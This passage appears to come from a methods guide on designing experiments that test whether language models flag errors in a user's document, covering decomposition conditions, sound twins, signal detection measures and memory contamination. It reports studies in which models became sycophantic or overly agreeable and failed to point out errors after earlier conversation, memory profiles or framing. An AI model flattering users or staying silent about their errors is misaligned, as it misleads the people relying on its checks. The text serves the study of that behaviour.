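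None of these studies tests the situation in the annual report example, where a user supplies the error, the model doesn't point it out while doing another task, and the investigator then asks the same neutral question in both designs. Song's models reviewed documents they had written themselves, after errors had been planted in them, while the models in the other two studies had given wrong answers to trivia questions. None of the three studies used sound twins, either. The code-rating experiment by Khullar and colleagues, which did favour the new session, remains the better-controlled comparison, but its models scored their own work rather than answering a question about a user's document.

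## How can a study tell these effects apart?

A study can separate the effects by adding conditions between the new session and the full conversation, so that each step changes one thing. With only those two conditions, if a model flags 80% of errors in new sessions and 55% in the original conversations, the 25-point gap could come from its own earlier answer, the original request or the extra length. The study also needs repeated samples and matching content without the errors. Otherwise, chance or a general tendency to object could be mistaken for recognizing the errors.

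### Four versions of the same question

Suppose the investigator asks the same neutral question about the same flawed reports in four contexts. The flag rates in this table are invented.

| Condition | What comes before the neutral question | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| B: new session | Nothing | 0.80 |
| F: filler | An unrelated exchange as long as the original one | 0.76 |
| D: masked answer | The framed exchange, with a placeholder for the model's answer | 0.68 |
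| C: full conversation | The framed exchange, with the model's own answer | 0.55 |

The filler, masked and full conversations should all be the same length, so she pads the placeholder until it is as long as the summary it replaces. If each letter stands for the flag rate in that condition, then

C − B = (C − D) + (D − F) + (F − B)

D and F each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the equation holds for any rates. With the invented numbers it reads

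−0.25 = −0.13 − 0.08 − 0.04

The model's answer costs 13 points, the other contents of the first exchange cost 8, and length costs 4.

The size of each effect depends on the order in which she adds the pieces. Suppose she also runs a version that keeps the summary but masks the request for it, and the model flags 70% of the errors. Adding the summary lowers the share flagged by 6 points when the request is hidden (0.76 to 0.70) and by 13 when it is visible. Adding the request lowers it by 8 points when the summary is hidden and by 15 when it is visible (0.70 to 0.55). Together they lower it by 21 points in either order, but each has a larger effect when the other is present, so no single figure describes the effect of the answer.

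Each step can also combine opposing effects. The 8 points for the other contents might be a loss of 15 from the original request and a gain of 7 because a second question sounds like a complaint. She should therefore run sound twins in all four conditions.

### What masking and filler disturb

A placeholder such as "xx" hides the answer but leaves a conversation that no user would normally have, which the model may treat as a sign that something went wrong. Telling the model about the masking, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, explains the placeholder but gives the model new information. Masking also hides the whole summary, when the investigator may only care about the wrong total in it. For a closer comparison, she can have the model write several summaries of the same report and choose two of similar length, one that repeats the total and one that leaves it out. Both summaries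 are on-policy, and neither has a visible gap or placeholder.

Filler can also make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how often models gave overly agreeable personal advice, with and without an earlier conversation in the input. Even synthetic conversations that didn't come from the user increased agreeableness by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model flags fewer flaws after filler, it may therefore have become more agreeable rather than worse at reading.

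The filler's content can also matter. Huang and Zhang gave models an earlier verdict preceded by text that described careful deliberation but contained no argument. This text had much of the effect that a real rationale of the same length had in keeping models from abandoning the verdict under pressure from a user. An investigator should therefore try several fillers on different subjects. If the flag rate varies as much between fillers as it does between filler and no filler, she can't attribute the 4 points to length.

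### Separating history from position

The filler and masked conditions also differ in where the report appears. After filler, the report is in the same message as the neutral question, whereas in the masked conversation it is two messages further back. The 8 points therefore include any effect of the report's position.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, dealt with a similar problem in research on tool errors. A model working as an agent calls outside programs, and when a call fails, it has to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues gave 13 open models a note that described the failure and said what to do. The wording of the note stayed the same, but its position changed, and so did the history around it:

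| Failed call | Position of the note |
|---|---|
| Removed from the conversation | End of the user's earlier message |
| Removed from the conversation | New user turn |
| Kept in the conversation | New user turn |

The top and bottom rows differ in both history and position. The middle row differs from each of them in only one of these, so a study that includes it can separate the two effects.

The top and bottom rows differed greatly for one family of models. When an error couldn't be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 2% of cases with the failed call removed and the note at the end of the earlier message, and in 100% of cases with the call kept and the note in a new turn. This comparison changes both the call's presence and the note's position, so it can't separate their effects. When the note was in a new turn both times, removing the call lowered the share of correct actions by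 an average of only 3.8 points in the seven smaller models and 1.9 points in the six larger ones. The note's position therefore seems to matter more than whether the failed call remains in the conversation.

The averages can't settle this for the Llama models. They cover three kinds of error, so the figure for the smaller models averages 21 results, one for each pairing of a model with a kind of error. A drop of 80 points in one of these would lower the average by only 3.8 points. In follow-up tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Woo and colleagues found that keeping the failed call also mattered. Anyone who adds a middle condition should examine its results separately for each model.

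In the missing condition for the annual report, the user pastes the report without asking for anything, the model replies that it has noted it, and the user then asks whether the figures are correct. The report is in the same place as in the original conversation, but the user hasn't asked for a summary. If the model flags 74% of errors in this condition, the report's position accounts for 2 points of the 8-point difference and the summary request accounts for the other 6.

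### Errors the model would have flagged anyway

Re-asking only about the errors that the model missed can make a prompt appear to suppress detection when it doesn't. Suppose a model flags any error 60% of the time, whatever the prompt. It summarises 100 flawed reports, flags 60 errors and misses 40. The investigator asks the neutral question about those 40 in new sessions, and the model flags 24 of them, or 60%. The request for a summary seems to have suppressed 24 detections, but the model would have flagged as many if the investigator had asked for the summaries again.

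Statisticians call this return to normal after an unusually bad first result regression to the mean.

Subtracting the model's overall detection rate doesn't correct for this, because the missed errors are usually harder than average. Suppose the model flags half of the errors 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Out of 100 errors, it flags 60 and misses 40, and 35 of those 40 come from the harder half. A second attempt with any prompt would flag about 15 of the 40, or 38%, rather than the overall 60%.

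A study can separate these effects by re-asking about the same 40 reports in new sessions with the framed prompt unchanged. If the model flags 15 errors with that prompt and 27 with the neutral question, the framing accounts for about 12 of the 27 and chance for the other 15.

A researcher can also collect several replies to every report in every condition, so that she doesn't have to select the misses. A few replies are weak evidence about any one report, though. A model that flags an error five times out of five could still miss it up to 45% of the time, by the usual one-sided 95% limit. Huang and Zhang collected 21 first answers to each moral question and calculated that even when all 21 match, the model could still give a different answer up to 13% of the time.

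In their results, when a user objected to a verdict that a model gave only occasionally, nine of ten models moved back to their usual verdict, by between 32.5 and 76.8 percentage points. The user's exact words made little difference. A researcher who started from those unusual verdicts would have mistaken most of this movement for deference to the user.

Some models' answers vary by chance more than others'. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models received an identical reasoning problem twice, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 75.1%. When the second problem was an equivalent version of the first, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 67.1% of the time. About three-quarters of its disagreements on the equivalent problems could therefore have occurred without any change to the prompt.

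Changing the wording of a prompt also adds variation. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. A neutral question and a request for a summary differ in many words besides the ones that matter, so an investigator should write several versions of each. She should also check whether the changes add or remove flags, because random variation does both, whereas suppression should mostly remove them.

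### Telling better detection from a lower threshold

Flag rates on flawed reports can't show whether a model has become better at finding errors or only quicker to object. Suppose the investigator runs each report and its sound twin with both versions of the request, and gets these invented results:

| Version | Flawed reports flagged | Sound twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 30% |
| Framed | 30% | 3% |

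On the flawed reports alone, the model seems to find 50 more errors in every 100 when asked the neutral question. But it also objects to ten times as many sound reports.

A study can separate the two explanations using signal detection theory, which assumes that each report produces some level of suspicion in the model. The levels for sound reports form a bell curve, and those for flawed reports form a curve of the same shape with a higher average. The model objects when its suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A model that can't tell flawed reports from sound ones has a d′ of 0.

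The two flag rates are enough to calculate the distance. With the neutral question, the model flags 30% of sound reports and 80% of flawed ones. In any bell curve, 30% of cases lie more than 0.52 standard deviations above the average, so the criterion is 0.52 standard deviations above the average for sound reports. Similarly, 80% of cases lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the average, so the criterion is 0.84 standard deviations below the average for flawed reports. The distance between the averages is the sum of these two values, about 1.37 standard deviations if they are added before rounding.

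With the framed version, the model flags 3% of sound reports, so the criterion is 1.88 above their average. It flags 30% of flawed reports, so the criterion is 0.52 above their average. The distance between the two averages is 1.88 − 0.52 = 1.36, almost the same as before.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the general formulas. If *H* is the flag rate for flawed reports, *FA* is the rate for sound ones, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

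d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

c = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*))

Here *c* is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a higher value means the model objects only on stronger evidence of a flaw. In the example, *c* rises from −0.16 to 1.20. The framing has made the model much less likely to object, but no worse at telling flawed reports from sound ones.

A different false alarm rate would change this conclusion. If the model had flagged 15% of the sound twins in the framed version instead of 3%, d′ would have fallen to 0.51, even with the flag rate for flawed reports still at 30%. The framing would then have made the model worse at telling flawed reports from their sound twins, perhaps because it no longer checked the figures.

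### Sensitivity and willingness in real models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a change in the models' judgments showed up only on the sound counterparts of the flawed items. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. When the restaurant reviews given to the models didn't name the restaurants, this account raised the share of sound recommendations that the models rejected from 39% to 60%. They rejected at least 99% of the flawed ones with or without it.

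The models became more suspicious, but no worse at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ didn't fall (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it). A study with only flawed recommendations would have shown no effect, because the models were already catching nearly all of them. In 98% of their correct rejections, the models named the requirement that the restaurant failed, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

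Models can also get similar scores while making opposite errors. Dong and colleagues tested two small models on when to call an outside tool. When cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally, gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini 64%. But gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi often called it when it shouldn't.

Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity also shifted the criterion directly. Training four models to imitate altered versions of themselves moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity.

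When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, a few reports can change d′ a lot. In the invented example, 3% of 100 sound twins is only three false alarms. With one false alarm, d′ would have been 1.80, and with six it would have been 1.03. With none, the formula gives infinity. The standard fix, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues used, is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each number of reports. This keeps d′ finite but doesn't make it precise, so a study needs many sound twins if false alarms are rare.

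The calculation also assumes that both curves have the same spread. If flawed reports vary more than sound ones, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative. The investigator asks for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, treats each level of confidence as a separate criterion, and calculates the area under the resulting ROC curve. This method doesn't assume a particular shape for the two curves.

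### Counting reports instead of replies

An investigator who collects ten replies to each of 100 reports has 1,000 replies but still only 100 reports. Replies to the same report tend to agree, so the later ones add less information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard formula for the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (replies per report − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between replies to the same report. If ρ is 0.5, ten replies per report give a design effect of 5.5, so the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

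The simplest solution is to reduce each report to one number before testing anything. To find the cost of the model's answer, the investigator takes the report's flag rate in the full conversation and subtracts its rate with the answer masked. She then averages these differences over all the reports:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of reports)

This removes the variation between easy and hard errors, as the paired comparison of framed and neutral versions does. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30 at every step, the standard error with 100 reports is 0.03, or 3 points. The 13 points for the answer and the 8 for the other contents are clearly different from zero, but the 4 for length are not. She would need about 440 reports for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

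A single report has no d′ of its own, so she can resample to see how much d′ varies. She draws 100 reports at random, allowing repeats, recalculates d′, and does this a thousand times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups this way, keeping all the replies to a question together. A report and its sound version belong in the same group because they share nearly all their text.

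A study can have far fewer groups than scored cases. In part of their research, Woo and colleagues scored 90 cases per condition, but these came from 19 messages in six coding sessions. For a larger model, keeping the failed call in the conversation raised the share of correct actions from 45.6% to 57.8% (p = 0.027), but leaving out one session could raise the p-value to 0.077. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a common minimum for standard errors of this kind.

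### Several comparisons and a changing model

The four conditions give three steps to test, which makes 15 tests across five models. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

In Holm's procedure, a common correction, the investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05. She stops at the first that fails. In the example above, the p-values are about 0.00001 for the answer, 0.008 for the other contents and 0.18 for length, so the first two pass. She has to include every comparison she made, including any she doesn't report.

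The model must also stay the same throughout. Companies update models without changing their names, so a researcher who runs the new sessions in March and the conversations in May may be comparing two models. She should request a dated version where the company offers one, mix the conditions over the same few days, and use the same settings for randomness, reasoning and maximum length in every condition.

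A model can reply differently to the same request even when its settings are fixed. *RCCM* (2026), a study of reasoning prompts, repeated 960 requests with the randomness turned off and everything else the researchers could control unchanged. Only 230 replies matched the originals word for word, although 882 were right or wrong as the originals were. Woo and colleagues avoided this problem by using software built to be exactly repeatable, and all 630 of the synthetic conversations they reran matched. This method eliminates random differences between conditions, but it shows only the model's most likely reply.

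A simple way to check the whole procedure is to run one condition twice and analyse the two runs as if they were different conditions. If the analysis finds a significant difference between two runs of the same new-session question, its other findings aren't trustworthy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this check in its method.

### When a new session isn't new

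Chat apps that carry notes between sessions can bring back some of the context the investigator meant to remove. They may also add a user profile or standing instructions, such as "keep answers short and don't add caveats", which would themselves frame the request.

Notes can carry over an error that the model has accepted. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and asks for a method of keeping everything. The agent records in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a later chat, the agent can't see the original conversation, but it can still rely on the note. In the annual report example, a note that the company's sales were $95 million would have a similar effect.

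Notes can also preserve the assistant's side of the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) varied whether an assistant supported or criticised a user's misconception, then tested later answers that drew on stored memories. With the Zep memory system, the rate of sycophantic answers to moral questions was 24.8% when the assistant had been supportive and 15.7% when it had been critical. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%. The first reply can therefore influence a second session that doesn't contain it, so consistency pressure may carry over between sessions.

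Memory profiles have a large effect on some models and no significant effect on others. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and had models give personal advice with and without a memory profile built from those conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama's rose by 25% when it had the conversations themselves.

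These results may not apply to a question about whether figures add up. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users. With a description, the models became more open to the user's position in debates and more likely to question the user's framing of the problem when giving personal advice. Extra length didn't explain the effects of the descriptions. On factual questions, the descriptions had no systematic effect, but the answers did change when the user challenged them.

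The safest approach is to use a developer interface with no memory and save the complete input for each request, including any standing instructions. An investigator who has to test a consumer app can measure the contamination instead. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares new sessions with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person. If both profiles change the result in the same way, the effect comes from having any profile at all. If only the user's own profile changes it, the effect depends on the information about that user.

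### Choosing a design

To find out whether a model can recognise an error, an investigator should ask a neutral question in a new session with no memory. She should pair each flawed item with a sound twin, collect several replies to each version, and compare models by d′ instead of flag rate. To find out whether an ordinary task suppresses recognition, she should add the framed version in separate new sessions, again with twins. Neither test requires shared conversations.

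To find out what users will experience, she should ask in the original conversation. The first answer should be the model's own, and the memory and standing instructions should be the ones the product uses, since here they are part of what she is measuring. She should report cases where the first reply repeated the error separately from cases where it left the error out. Comparing the results with a new-session condition shows how many fewer flags the model raises in the original conversation. The filler and masked conditions are worth running only if that drop is large and she wants to reduce it. If most of the drop comes from the model's answer, for example, a developer could hide old answers when a user asks for a check. Hiding them wouldn't help if most of the drop came from the original request.

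For routine checking of work, the sensible default is a new session that includes any facts the reviewer needs from the conversation. It may be better to leave out the author's account of how carefully the work was done, because such accounts led models to reject many sound recommendations. For this purpose, the cause of a missed error matters less than the balance between missed errors and false alarms, which depends on how common errors are.

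Suppose 50 of every 1,000 reports contain an error. A reviewer with the neutral rates from the example would flag 40 of them, along with 285 sound reports, so about one flag in eight would be correct. A reviewer with the framed rates would flag 15 flawed reports and about 29 sound ones, so about one flag in three would be correct. The two reviewers have almost the same d′, but the first is more suspicious. It finds 25 more errors and raises about 256 more false alarms, roughly ten for each extra error. That may be acceptable for a company's published accounts but probably not for its internal newsletters.
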